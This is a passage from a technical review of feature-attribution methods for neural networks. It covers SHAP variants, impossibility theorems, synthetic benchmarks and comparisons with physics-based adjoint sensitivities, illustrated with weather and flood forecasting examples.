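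These models are equally accurate, or nearly so, but use the inputs in different ways. Statisticians call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Correlation makes the set larger because a model can replace one input with another and lose little accuracy. Past weather data cannot show which of the three sensor models is best, although they would behave very differently if one sensor failed.

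Real networks differ in this way too. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify heart recordings and were trained on the same data from different random starting points. All were accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The figure was 0.57 even for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm. An experiment with 360 networks on synthetic climate data linked this kind of variation to the strength of the correlations between inputs.

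Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, not that the scores add up to the right total. If equally accurate models rank two inputs in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change from one model to another, and a ranking that stays the same misdescribes at least one of them. The only way to avoid this is to declare the two inputs tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

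How uneven the scores become depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, which build a prediction from many small decision trees in sequence, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the scores of two equally informative inputs with correlation $\rho$. At a correlation of 0.9, one input, determined by chance, gets about five times the score of the other. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions about how the trees use the inputs. For the Lasso, a linear method that keeps few inputs, the ratio is infinite because the model may drop one of the pair.

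In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 separately trained models. This reduced the rate of flips to below 1%, and it ranks interchangeable inputs as tied. In the sensor example, averaging over equal numbers of the first two models gives each sensor a score of 1. Training 25 copies is realistic for a small flood model but takes a lot of computation for a global weather model. The average also describes the group of models, while the forecaster may need to know about the one that issued the warning.

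### The dispute over which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version. They start from the fact that a model is a piece of software, and the numbers fed into it cause its output. This holds whatever the causal relations in the real weather are. To find the effect of one number, one should set it to its actual value and leave the others with the distribution they would otherwise have had. In the notation of the causality researcher Judea Pearl, where "do" means setting a value rather than observing it, this gives

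$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal version. The conditional version treats setting a value as equivalent to observing it. A high reading on the second sensor suggests that the first is also high, so the second gets credit for the first's effect. SHAP's developers defined their scores with the conditional version and used the marginal one as a convenient approximation. On this view, the marginal version is the correct one, and attempts to improve the approximation made SHAP worse.

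Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, taking an input's correct score to be its weight times its distance from the average. The marginal scores came much closer to the correct scores. But for a linear model that formula gives the marginal Shapley value, so the test measures how far the two versions differ and cannot show which is better.

The case for the conditional version starts with the off-manifold inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that feeding a model these impossible combinations is not a controlled experiment on how it works, because training did not constrain its response to them. Sarpong and Commey report a related objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland, who found that marginal scores for highly correlated inputs can be implausibly large. The scores of 6 and −4 for a prediction of 2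 are a small example.

Frye and colleagues' experiment on detecting outliers is their most relevant to extreme events. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the other 1%, the first five were readings of the opposite value, which made the case an outlier. They trained a detector that classified every case correctly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five inputs got the five highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Far fewer of the conditional explanations were wrong.

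The marginal version failed because combining inputs from different cases breaks the correlations between them. The detector identified outliers by their broken correlations, so the explanation method created new outliers. A model that detects unusual combinations of weather conditions could plausibly have the same problem, although this experiment used synthetic data with an unusually clean structure.

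Their other main argument is that two models that behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the two networks' conditional scores stayed similar. A company could therefore use marginal scores to hide discrimination that continues through correlated inputs. Defenders of marginal scores can reply that zero is correct, since the adjusted network no longer responds to the entry for sex. That is true of the software, but the score would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether men and women get different predictions.

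Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), two of whom had developed SHAP, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. Their first test used a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. They ranked each applicant's characteristics by score and reset them to the average one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster, because the conditional ranking led them to change some characteristics that the model hardly used.

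Their second test used the model to learn about the world. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A Lasso model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, even if one of the dropped genes is the real driver. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across the group. They also used marginal scores to explain an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated inputs. This worked about as well and took seconds, while the conditional calculation needed six hours of preparation.

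Chen and colleagues' position seems the most convincing. An engineer who wants to know how a forecast would change if a river gauge failed needs marginal scores, while conditional scores are more useful to a hydrologist who wants to know which gauges carry information about floods. But calling conditional scores "true to the data" is misleading if it suggests that every credited input is related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that both kinds of score, along with Integrated Gradients and LRP, give credit to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose waves disturb a river gauge and a second instrument measures only the waves. A good model subtracts the wave reading from the gauge reading, so the wave reading gets credit even though waves are unrelated to the flood.

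### The impossibility theorem

Even without correlation, a score can be a poor guide to how the model behaves near the case at hand. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved this for every method that is both complete and linear. As with Integrated Gradients, complete scores add up to the difference from the baseline prediction, which is an average if the baseline is a whole distribution of cases. Linearity concerns models that simply add up separate functions of each input. For such a model, a linear method gives each input the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties fix the scores of any such model:

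$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties.

The theorem makes two further assumptions. The user is asking about a neighbourhood, such as rainfall within 10 mm of today's, and the baseline must include values outside it. The possible models must also include functions that behave one way inside the neighbourhood and another way outside it. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but purely linear models do not.

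Three flood models that take only rain as input illustrate the proof. Today's rain is 80 mm, the baseline is 20 mm, and each model predicts a flow of 100 cubic metres per second for today.

| Model | Predicted flow at 20 mm | Effect of slightly more rain today | Score for rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Flow rises | +60 |
| B | 160 | Flow rises | −60 |
| C | 40 | Flow falls | +60 |

Models A and B can be identical for all rainfall between 70 and 90 mm, yet their scores have opposite signs. Models A and C have the same score but respond to more rain in opposite ways. The general proof works the same way. One can choose any behaviour near today's input, then change the function far away, where the baseline lies, to give the score any desired value. The same construction works when there are other inputs because, by linearity, their functions do not affect this input's score.

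Every score is therefore compatible with every local behaviour. Any rule for reading the scores, such as "a positive score means that more rain raises the flow", has one worst-case rate of correct answers when more rain does raise the flow and another when it does not. The two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues draw similar conclusions for two practical tasks: detecting whether a model relies on an input it should ignore, and finding which change to the inputs would improve the outcome.

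The scores are correct despite the theorem. Model B predicts 60 cubic metres per second less at 80 mm than at 20 mm, and its score reflects that difference. The mistake is to read an attribution score as a sensitivity. The theorem also concerns the worst case. A flood model trained on real rivers is unlikely to predict less water after more rain, and if a developer can guarantee that it never does, models B and C are ruled out. Experiments are needed to measure how often scores mislead people about real forecast models.

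The theorem does not cover some methods. The gradient gives the correct direction for a sufficiently small change, but that direction may be wrong for a change of 10 mm. The proof covers only the marginal version of SHAP. It does not carry over directly to the conditional version, because in the two-sensor example that version gives the unused second sensor a score of 1, while linearity would require zero. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for tracing a language model's output to its internal components, is neither complete nor linear. Its scores matter only in comparison with each other, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. A method that the theorem does not cover may still be unreliable.

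Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. A forecaster who wants to know what another 5 mm of rain would do can change the input from 80 mm to 85 mm and compare the predictions. This is simple and often takes little compute, but it is harder on a weather map, where neighbouring grid cells are correlated. Raising the humidity in one cell while leaving its neighbours alone creates an off-manifold input, so the forecaster has to choose a change that the atmosphere could make.

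### Later theory

Two papers from 2025 examine when the problem becomes less severe. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider smooth models and methods that are complete, linear and give zero to any input that never affects the output. They prove that the scores of any such method equal

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R_{x_0})$$

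The first term multiplies each input's gradient at a reference point $x_0$ by the input's distance from the baseline $x'$. The second term is the score for the part of the model that a straight-line approximation leaves out. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the scores do not change abruptly with the model, the second term is at most $L_x d M/2$, where $L_x$ measures how sensitive the scores are to changes in the model, $d$ is the number of inputs and $M$ is the model's greatest curvature.

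So on a nearly linear model, the scores reveal the local behaviour, and the methods nearly agree. This helps little when predicting extremes, because curvature is very high at thresholds, and a limit that grows with the number of inputs guarantees almost nothing for a map with thousands of cells. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual requirements are too restrictive. They keep only linearity, and build explanations of complex models by adding up explanations of very simple ones.

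In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether a reader learns anything new about a model from an explanation of its prediction. They start with all the models that could have produced the prediction, then keep those that would also have produced the explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its members can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the slope can change just beyond the point where it was measured. The gradient becomes informative if the model's slope and curvature are known to be small.

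These results are stricter than the impossibility theorem in that they also apply to gradients. But they also suggest a remedy, which is for developers to state how far from the case an explanation remains valid. In the flood model with 80 mm of rain and 60 mm of water in the soil, a gradient of 1 means little by itself. If the forecaster also knows that the gradient holds until the total water falls from 140 to 100 mm, they can conclude that 10 mm less rain would reduce the runoff by 10 mm, and that 40 mm less would prevent it.

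## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Proofs about worst cases do not show how often explanations go wrong in practice. Researchers cannot measure this with weather records, because nobody knows how much each grid cell contributed to a forecast. Some therefore write their own formula, generate artificial data from it, train a network on those data and check whether an explanation method recovers the formula.

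The check is fair only if the network has learned the formula. If it has learned a different one that forecasts equally well, an accurate explanation of the network will look wrong.

### Artificial seas

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built an early benchmark of this kind for climate research. Their inputs were a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 cells spanning 10 degrees of latitude and longitude. Each cell held the temperature's departure from its seasonal average. They drew the maps at random, using the correlations between cells in real monthly observations, so the maps had realistic patches of warm and cold water.

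The output stood for some feature of a region's climate, and was a sum of one function per cell:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each function is a line with five bends that passes through zero when the cell is at its average. The bends allow warm and cold water to have unequal effects, as El Niño and its cold counterpart La Niña do on rainfall outside the tropics. Neighbouring cells have similar functions. No cell's effect depends on any other cell, so the contribution of cell $i$, compared with an average sea (a baseline of zero), is $C_i(x_i)$. With any other baseline $x'$, the correct contribution would be $C_i(x_i) - C_i(x'_i)$.

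The researchers trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the other 100,000. It explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the test output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They then applied each explanation method to the network's prediction for every test map and calculated the correlation between the method's scores and the known contributions. A correlation of 1 means that the scores and the contributions have the same pattern, though not necessarily the same scale.

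Plain gradients had an average correlation of almost zero with the known contributions. So did Smooth Gradient, which averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. In one test map, the gradients were negative over the eastern tropical Pacific and positive over the tropical Atlantic, while the known contributions had the opposite signs. This can happen because a cell's contribution depends on its temperature as well as on the gradient. If the output rises by 0.5 for each degree of warming in two cells, and one is 2°C warmer than average and the other 2°C colder, the first contributes +1 and the second −1, but the gradient is 0.5 for both. The gradients may have measured sensitivity accurately, but they can't be used as attribution scores here.

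Four methods reached an average of about 0.8: Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, the LRP epsilon rule with $\varepsilon$ set to zero, and occlusion, which sets one cell to zero and records the change in the output. Occlusion would recover the known contributions exactly if it were applied to the formula itself, because setting cell $i$ to zero removes only $C_i(x_i)$. Its imperfect score must therefore come from differences between the network and the formula. These differences can be large in a single case, despite the 99%. For one test map, the correct output was 0.066 and the network predicted 0.080, an error of more than 20%.

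The linear regression is stronger evidence for the same point. Input×Gradient describes a linear model exactly, but its scores for the regression had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the known contributions, because the regression had not learned the formula correctly.

The LRP alpha1-beta0 rule wrongly gives every cell the sign of the prediction. When the prediction was positive, the rule assigned positive scores across the Atlantic, although the Atlantic had lowered the output. When the prediction was negative, no cell got a positive score. In a single-unit flood model, the rule gives a score of zero to a reservoir that holds water back. With more layers, it can give the reservoir a positive score, as if it caused runoff. Suppose one hidden unit computes the reservoir's value plus four times the rain, another computes three times the reservoir's value, and the output is the first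 minus the second. If both inputs are 1, the output is 5 − 3 = 2, to which rain contributes +4 and the reservoir −2. The rule leaves out the second unit because it lowers the output, then splits the 2 between rain and the reservoir in the ratio 4 to 1, so rain gets +1.6 and the reservoir gets +0.4.

In one example, the rule's results had a correlation of 0.58 with the known contributions, even when the researchers ignored the signs of those contributions. A closely related method, Deep Taylor decomposition, gave similar maps for positive predictions but none for negative ones, so it could not explain a drought forecast expressed as a negative departure from average rainfall.

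### Shapes and atmospheric rivers

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, used convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. Their artificial images measured 65 by 65 pixels and contained circles and squares of random size and position. They trained the network on 450,000 images to identify which of the two shapes covered more area. It classified over 99% of another 50,000 images correctly.

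For the answer "squares", the researchers counted each pixel in a square as +1 and each pixel in a circle as −1, compared with a blank image. This explanation is a little less certain than the one for the seas. A pixel belongs to a square only because of its neighbours, so giving every pixel equal credit is a sensible convention, but someone could defend a different way of dividing the credit.

| Method | Correlation with known answer, sea-surface maps | Correlation with known answer, example images of shapes |
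|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Smooth Gradient | About 0 | Not scored |
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP epsilon rule | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | About 0.8 | Not tested |
| Deep SHAP | Not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP alpha1-beta0 rule | 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP composite rule | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

The composite rule did best, getting the signs right and producing smooth maps. It uses the epsilon rule in the network's last layers and alpha1-beta0 in the convolutional layers. The methods that rely directly on gradients produced noisier maps, which the researchers attribute partly to gradient shattering, in which the gradients of neighbouring pixels vary more erratically as a network gets deeper.

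A further test reversed some of these rankings. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer of the network so that all its predictions stayed the same. The shapes now had the value 0 and the background −1. Deep SHAP gave much the same explanation as before, but the composite rule, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients now gave the interior of every shape a score of zero and highlighted only the outlines. Setting the baseline for Integrated Gradients to −1, the new value of a blank image, would have prevented this. The composite rule, which was the most accurate method in the first test, has no baseline to change, so it failed here even though only the way the data were recorded had changed.

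These scores date from 2021 and 2022 and come from networks far smaller than current global weather models, so they are better evidence of the faults each method can have than of which method to use now.

To see whether the same faults appear with weather data, the researchers explained a network that counts atmospheric rivers, the long, narrow bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain. Experts had marked the rivers on maps of 456 days of simulated weather. The researchers cut each day's map into six pieces, trained the network on 2,370 pieces and tested it on 366. The network used wind and moisture to classify each piece as containing no river, one, or at least two, and it was right 62% of the time.

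The network correctly classified one piece with two rivers. For this piece, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients produced maps too noisy to interpret, while the LRP composite rule and Deep SHAP highlighted winds associated with the rivers. The researchers also examined why the network had not classified the piece as "no river", and got roughly the same patterns with the opposite sign. They concluded that the network had relied on the rivers.

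That conclusion depends partly on the explanation looking plausible. The researchers note that the experts' marks cannot serve as the right answer, because the network may use information from elsewhere on the map, and a network that is wrong 38% of the time could easily be doing so. It is also risky to prefer a method for its clean maps, because the alpha1-beta0 maps of circles and squares were clean and many of their signs were wrong.

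Mamalakis and colleagues recommend comparing several methods with the weaknesses of each in mind. This is better than trusting one method, but it would be a mistake to choose an explanation by counting the methods that support it. Input×Gradient and the LRP epsilon rule, for example, do the same calculation on a ReLU network, so that calculation would be counted twice. Radke, Fuchs and colleagues later explained networks that detect tropical cyclones as well as atmospheric rivers in simulated weather (*Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, 2025).

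### What correlation does to 360 networks

The gap between network and formula in the sea-surface benchmark raises the question of what happens when inputs are even more strongly correlated. A later experiment tested this with the same kind of artificial sea, now with 460 ocean cells, and the same kind of formula. The researchers started from the observed correlations and strengthened them in nine steps:

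$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,\Sigma_{\text{old}} + w\,J$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations between cells, $J$ is a table of ones, and $w$ rises from 0.1 in the first step to 0.9 in the last. Each step moves every pair of cells closer to perfect correlation. By this formula, two cells with no correlation in the real ocean have a correlation of 0.10 after the first step, 0.70 after the fourth and 0.94 after the sixth.

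For each of the nine strengths, the researchers generated training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps. They trained ten networks on each set, 360 in all. The ten differed only in their random starting weights. They explained the networks' predictions with Input×Gradient and SHAP, and used plain gradients as a check. SHAP needed 10,000 runs of the network per map, because with 5,000 the scores still changed when the calculation was repeated. The researchers also tried LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case, but dropped it because its scores had almost no correlation with the known contributions.

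With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between the explanations and the known contributions. The average rose at first, probably because similar neighbours made the task easier to learn. But agreement varied more from one explanation to another, with some matching the known contributions closely and others badly, and this variation grew sharply from the sixth step onwards. The scores were also distributed over more cells.

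A correlation of 0.94 is unrealistic for distant parts of the ocean, but neighbouring cells on a fine weather grid can easily be that similar. The problem could therefore occur in real data, and the result probably matters more for detailed maps than for coarse ones.

The researchers also calculated two faithfulness scores, which test whether changing the highly scored cells changes the network's output. These held steady or rose slightly as the correlations strengthened. The researchers infer that the explanations still described the networks accurately, and that the networks had learned different functions. This is possible because models can make identical forecasts while relying on different inputs, as in the two-sensor example. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because a good score does not guarantee a correct explanation, and because calculating both scores involves overwriting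 cells with fixed values, which creates off-manifold maps.

Their other evidence comes from grouping cells into square blocks. They scored each block in two ways, by running SHAP on the whole block and by running it on single cells and adding up the scores. The results were nearly identical, which the researchers take as a sign that correlation had not corrupted SHAP. This evidence seems weak, because when a function is a sum of one term per cell, a block's score always equals the sum of its cells' scores, however strongly the cells are correlated. A network that has roughly learned such a sum will pass the test almost automatically. In a real fog model, the choice of groups changed the explanations considerably.

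Grouping cells is still useful, because agreement with the known contributions improved substantially when the researchers went from single cells to two-by-two blocks. If two neighbouring cells score 3 and 1 for one network, and 1 and 3 for another, the pair scores 4 for both. But grouping loses detail. On this coarse grid, a two-by-two block spans more than 2,000 kilometres from north to south.

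Adding training data improved the explanations most. With a million training maps, nearly all the explanations closely matched the known contributions at every strength of correlation. Few people who study the real ocean can get that much data, since a century of monthly observations provides only 1,200 maps. The networks trained on 1,000 maps are therefore a more realistic guide to how well explanations work on real observations.

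The more closely the ten networks' explanations agreed with each other, the more closely they agreed with the known contributions, and the relationship was roughly linear. A researcher who doesn't know the right answer and can't get more data can therefore train several networks and distrust explanations that vary between them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because ten flood models trained on the same record might all rely on the same faulty gauge.

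### What the sums leave out

The sea-surface benchmarks all use sums of separate functions, one for each input. Mamalakis and colleagues chose sums deliberately, because nobody can dispute how much each input contributes to a sum. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both return exactly $C_i(x_i)$ for these sums when the baseline is zero. The earlier flood model is different, because $\max(0, \text{rain} + \text{soil} - 100)$ is not a function of rain plus a function of soil, and the two methods divide its runoff differently even from the same baseline. The benchmarks therefore remove one of the main reasons for the methods to disagree, and a high score in them is little evidence that a method works for heavy rain on wet ground.

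The scores also give little information about extremes. Mamalakis and colleagues found that the highest tenth of their outputs came from seas resembling La Niña and the lowest tenth from seas resembling El Niño, but they summarised the scores over all the test maps together. A stricter test could use only the 1,000 of the 100,000 test maps with outputs in the top 1%. Even that would overstate how well the methods work when extremes are scarce, because the network had about 9,000 such cases to learn from, whereas a network with 1,000 training maps would have about ten.

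### Newer benchmarks

*XAI-Units* (2025) argues for handcrafted networks, whose weights the researcher sets directly, because an imperfectly trained network may not match the formula behind its synthetic data, and answers derived from that data may then not fit the network. Handcrafting makes the right answer more certain, but a handcrafted network may lack the quirks that make trained ones hard to explain.

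Another response is to measure the right explanation on the trained network itself. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) trained a network on three inputs to predict whether a weighted sum of curves exceeded a threshold. They then lowered one input at a time by a hundredth of its range and recorded how much the network's output changed. These changes show how the network responds to each input, even if it has not learned the rule it was trained to predict.

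Plain gradients, which had failed completely on the artificial seas, came first here with a score of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Integrated Gradients scored 0.64 and SHAP 0.60. Both results follow from what the researchers counted as the right answer. Here it was a sensitivity, the effect of a tiny step, which is what a gradient measures. The sea-surface benchmark instead used contributions, which compare today's map with an average sea. Anyone choosing a method by its benchmark score should first check whether the benchmark tested for sensitivities or contributions.

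No method did well throughout. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also trained a network on silhouettes of birds, some of them incomplete, so that removing parts such as wings would not make the images off-manifold. None of the six methods they tried on the images scored above 0.38 for similarity. On time series made from the birds' outlines, a method that hides random stretches of the series scored highest, at 0.52, and SHAP scored 0.007. The researchers suspect that SHAP failed because it treated every time step as a separate input, which is a reason to be cautious about hour-by-hour explanations of river forecasts.

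Oh (2026) studies interactions in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, using known functions that contain them. Oh's method compares an input's effect by itself with its effect when the other inputs have their actual values. In the flood model, raising the rain from an ordinary day's 20 mm to 80 mm adds 30 mm of runoff on ordinary soil and 40 mm on the soil of the flood day. The extra 10 mm is the interaction, and the method would label rain "amplified". For the storm on dry soil, it would label rain "gated", because the dry soil cancels an effect that the rain would otherwise have.

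Oh tested the method on the functions and on models trained to imitate them, which separates errors of explanation from errors of learning. The method found every interaction in the functions and no false ones. On the trained models, its labels matched the logic of the original function in 95% of cases, though existing interaction measures were slightly better at finding which inputs interact. In real datasets, about half of the pairs of inputs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. Inputs with similar SHAP values can therefore act in different ways, which matters if a flood needs both heavy rain and wet ground.

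Another new tool, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), keeps the simpler design. It adds a distinctive feature to a background series at a known time and checks whether the scores point to it. This tests whether a method finds the right moment, but not whether it can handle two conditions that matter only together.

None of these benchmarks tests rare events separately, but rarity can make explanations less stable. Caraker and colleagues report that rankings of inputs vary more between retrained models when one of two outcomes is rarer. Comparing retrained networks therefore seems especially worthwhile for extreme events.

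A benchmark closer to real weather would need inputs that interact as they do in the atmosphere and a right explanation that does not depend on an invented sum. Higgs and colleagues derive such an explanation from the equations of a simple physical system.

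## Explanations compared with the equations of physics

Meteorologists were calculating sensitivities long before neural networks could forecast the weather. For example, they calculated where a small error in today's measurements would most worsen the forecast of a storm two days ahead, so that they could send research aircraft to measure there. They used adjoint sensitivity, which is the gradient of a forecast quantity with respect to the starting conditions, computed from a physics-based model. A saliency map is the same gradient computed from a neural network. For a weather model, physics can therefore supply a reference explanation that does not depend on the network.

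### The same gradient from two models

The direct way to measure a sensitivity is to change one starting value slightly, rerun the forecast and record the difference. A weather model has millions of starting values, so this would take millions of runs. An adjoint model finds all the sensitivities in one pass by working backwards through the forecast:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = M_1^{\top} M_2^{\top}\cdots M_n^{\top}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n}$$

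Here $J$ is the forecast quantity, such as the average wind speed in a box around the storm, $x_0$ is the starting state and $x_n$ is the final state. Each $M_k$ is a table of how much a slight change in each value before step $k$ changes each value after that step. The symbol $\top$ means that the calculation uses the table from outputs to inputs.

Suppose an extra gram of moisture per kilogram of air over the ocean at noon adds half a gram at the coast by evening, and each extra gram at the coast adds 4 mm of rain overnight. The backward pass starts with the 4 mm and multiplies it by 0.5, so the sensitivity of the rain to the moisture over the ocean is 2 mm per gram.

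Training a neural network uses the same backward calculation, called backpropagation, so standard software computes the network's sensitivities automatically. The adjoint of a physics-based model is hard to write and maintain. It also becomes unreliable over periods longer than a few days, because it assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to the change's size.

### Three references from the Lorenz equations

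Higgs and colleagues chose a system whose equations they could differentiate exactly. In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reduced the motion of a fluid heated from below to three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

The variable $x$ is the strength of the circulation, $y$ is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and $z$ measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. With $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$, the system is chaotic. Its path forms two lobes, like the wings of a butterfly. The system circles within one lobe for a while, then crosses to the other through an unstable region between them.

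Differentiating the equations shows how small errors $\delta x$, $\delta y$ and $\delta z$ develop:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} &= \sigma(\delta y - \delta x)\\
\frac{d\,\delta y}{dt} &= (\rho - z)\,\delta x - \delta y - x\,\delta z\\
\frac{d\,\delta z}{dt} &= y\,\delta x + x\,\delta y - \beta\,\delta z
\end{aligned}$$

Where the system crosses between the lobes, $x$ and $y$ are close to zero, so the terms that connect $z$ to the other two variables almost vanish. An error in $z$ then shrinks and barely affects $x$ or $y$. Errors in $x$ and $y$ amplify each other, and even small ones can determine which lobe the system enters next.

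The researchers simulated 200,000 steps and trained a small network on part of the record. The network took the current values of the three variables and predicted their values 25 steps later, explaining 99.99% of the variance in the test data (R² = 0.9999). The researchers then used seven methods to explain its forecasts at 500 points. Each explanation had nine scores, one for each pair of input and output.

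To obtain the references, they took the formulas of three explanation methods and replaced the network's derivatives with those of the Lorenz equations.

| Family | Methods | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Saliency | Effect of a small change in each input |
| Attribution with a built-in baseline | Input×Gradient; LRP with the epsilon, gamma and alpha1-beta0 rules | That effect multiplied by the input's value |
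| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values | That effect averaged along a line from the baseline and multiplied by the input's distance from it |

Only the reference for saliency is an established diagnostic in weather forecasting. Higgs and colleagues constructed the other two references for this experiment. The gamma rule gives extra weight to contributions that raised the prediction but still counts those that lowered it.

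The researchers found the same three families when they compared the methods' scores with each other. Input×Gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with the epsilon and gamma rules, while saliency had almost no correlation with any method in that family. The families were harder to tell apart when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, as many studies do when they rank inputs by importance.

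The choice of reference affected agreement on the sizes of the scores more than agreement on their signs. The sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for the alpha1-beta0 rule, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the wrong one. The signs agreed with the matching reference 90% to 100% of the time. They still agreed with the wrong one 65% to 76% of the time, because the equations largely fix the direction of each effect, whichever formula is applied.

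Some of this grouping was inevitable, since each reference shares a formula with methods in its family. But a sound explanation can score badly against the wrong reference, as Integrated Gradients does against an adjoint sensitivity. The alpha1-beta0 rule's poor result has a different cause. Other methods explained the same network well, so the problem must be the rule itself, which discards contributions that lower the prediction.

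The choice of baseline can also bring what a method measures closer to what another family of methods measures. Higgs and colleagues first calculated Shapley values relative to the average state. When they instead used real states close to the one they were explaining, the pattern of importance resembled that of saliency, because the comparison now involved only small changes.

### Good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

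The explanations matched the equations of physics worst within the lobes, where the network's forecasts were best, and better in the unstable region between the lobes, where the forecasts were worse.

To measure this, the researchers calculated how much more strongly the equations stretch small errors in one direction than in another. This ratio is high in the unstable region. As the ratio rose, the mismatch between explanation and reference fell for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80, while the network's forecast error rose slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

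This can happen because networks are trained to predict the right values, and they can do that with the wrong slopes. Suppose the true output rises by 0.5 for each unit of an input, and the network's output matches it except for a ripple 0.01 high that repeats every 0.1 units. The forecast is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between about −0.13 and 1.13, so a saliency map of this network could have the wrong sign.

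Small errors hardly grow within the lobes, so a network can have many wrong sets of sensitivities and still forecast well there. In the unstable region, a network that learned the wrong direction of growth would make large errors, which training would tend to correct.

The result may somewhat overstate the mismatch, because the measure compares the directions of the sensitivities and ignores their overall size. It therefore penalises a wrong pattern within a lobe heavily even if all the sensitivities there are tiny. The link between instability and forecast error was also weak. If the same pattern held in the atmosphere, explanations might be more realistic for a rapidly strengthening storm than for a calm week, but Higgs and colleagues note that nobody has tested this in operational models.

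In a larger experiment, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated the kind of flow that Lorenz's equations simplify, a layer of fluid heated from below, on a grid of 128 by 64 points. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* reports the results. They trained four networks on the same 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. Each network's average error stayed below about 12% for 100 steps. They then used each network to calculate how the average temperature of a small region at step 20 depended on the earlier state of the fluid, and for comparison did the same calculation with the adjoint of the simulation itself.

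| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average error of sensitivities (0 is perfect) | Similarity of pattern (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | Almost 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | Almost 2 | 0.3 |

A map of zeros would have an error of 1 on this measure, and three of the four networks did worse. In one example, the adjoint showed a continuous band of sensitivity upstream of the region, along the edge of a plume that later flowed into it. The Swin Transformer's map showed this band as separate patches of positive and negative sensitivity, although the network's forecasts were the second most accurate.

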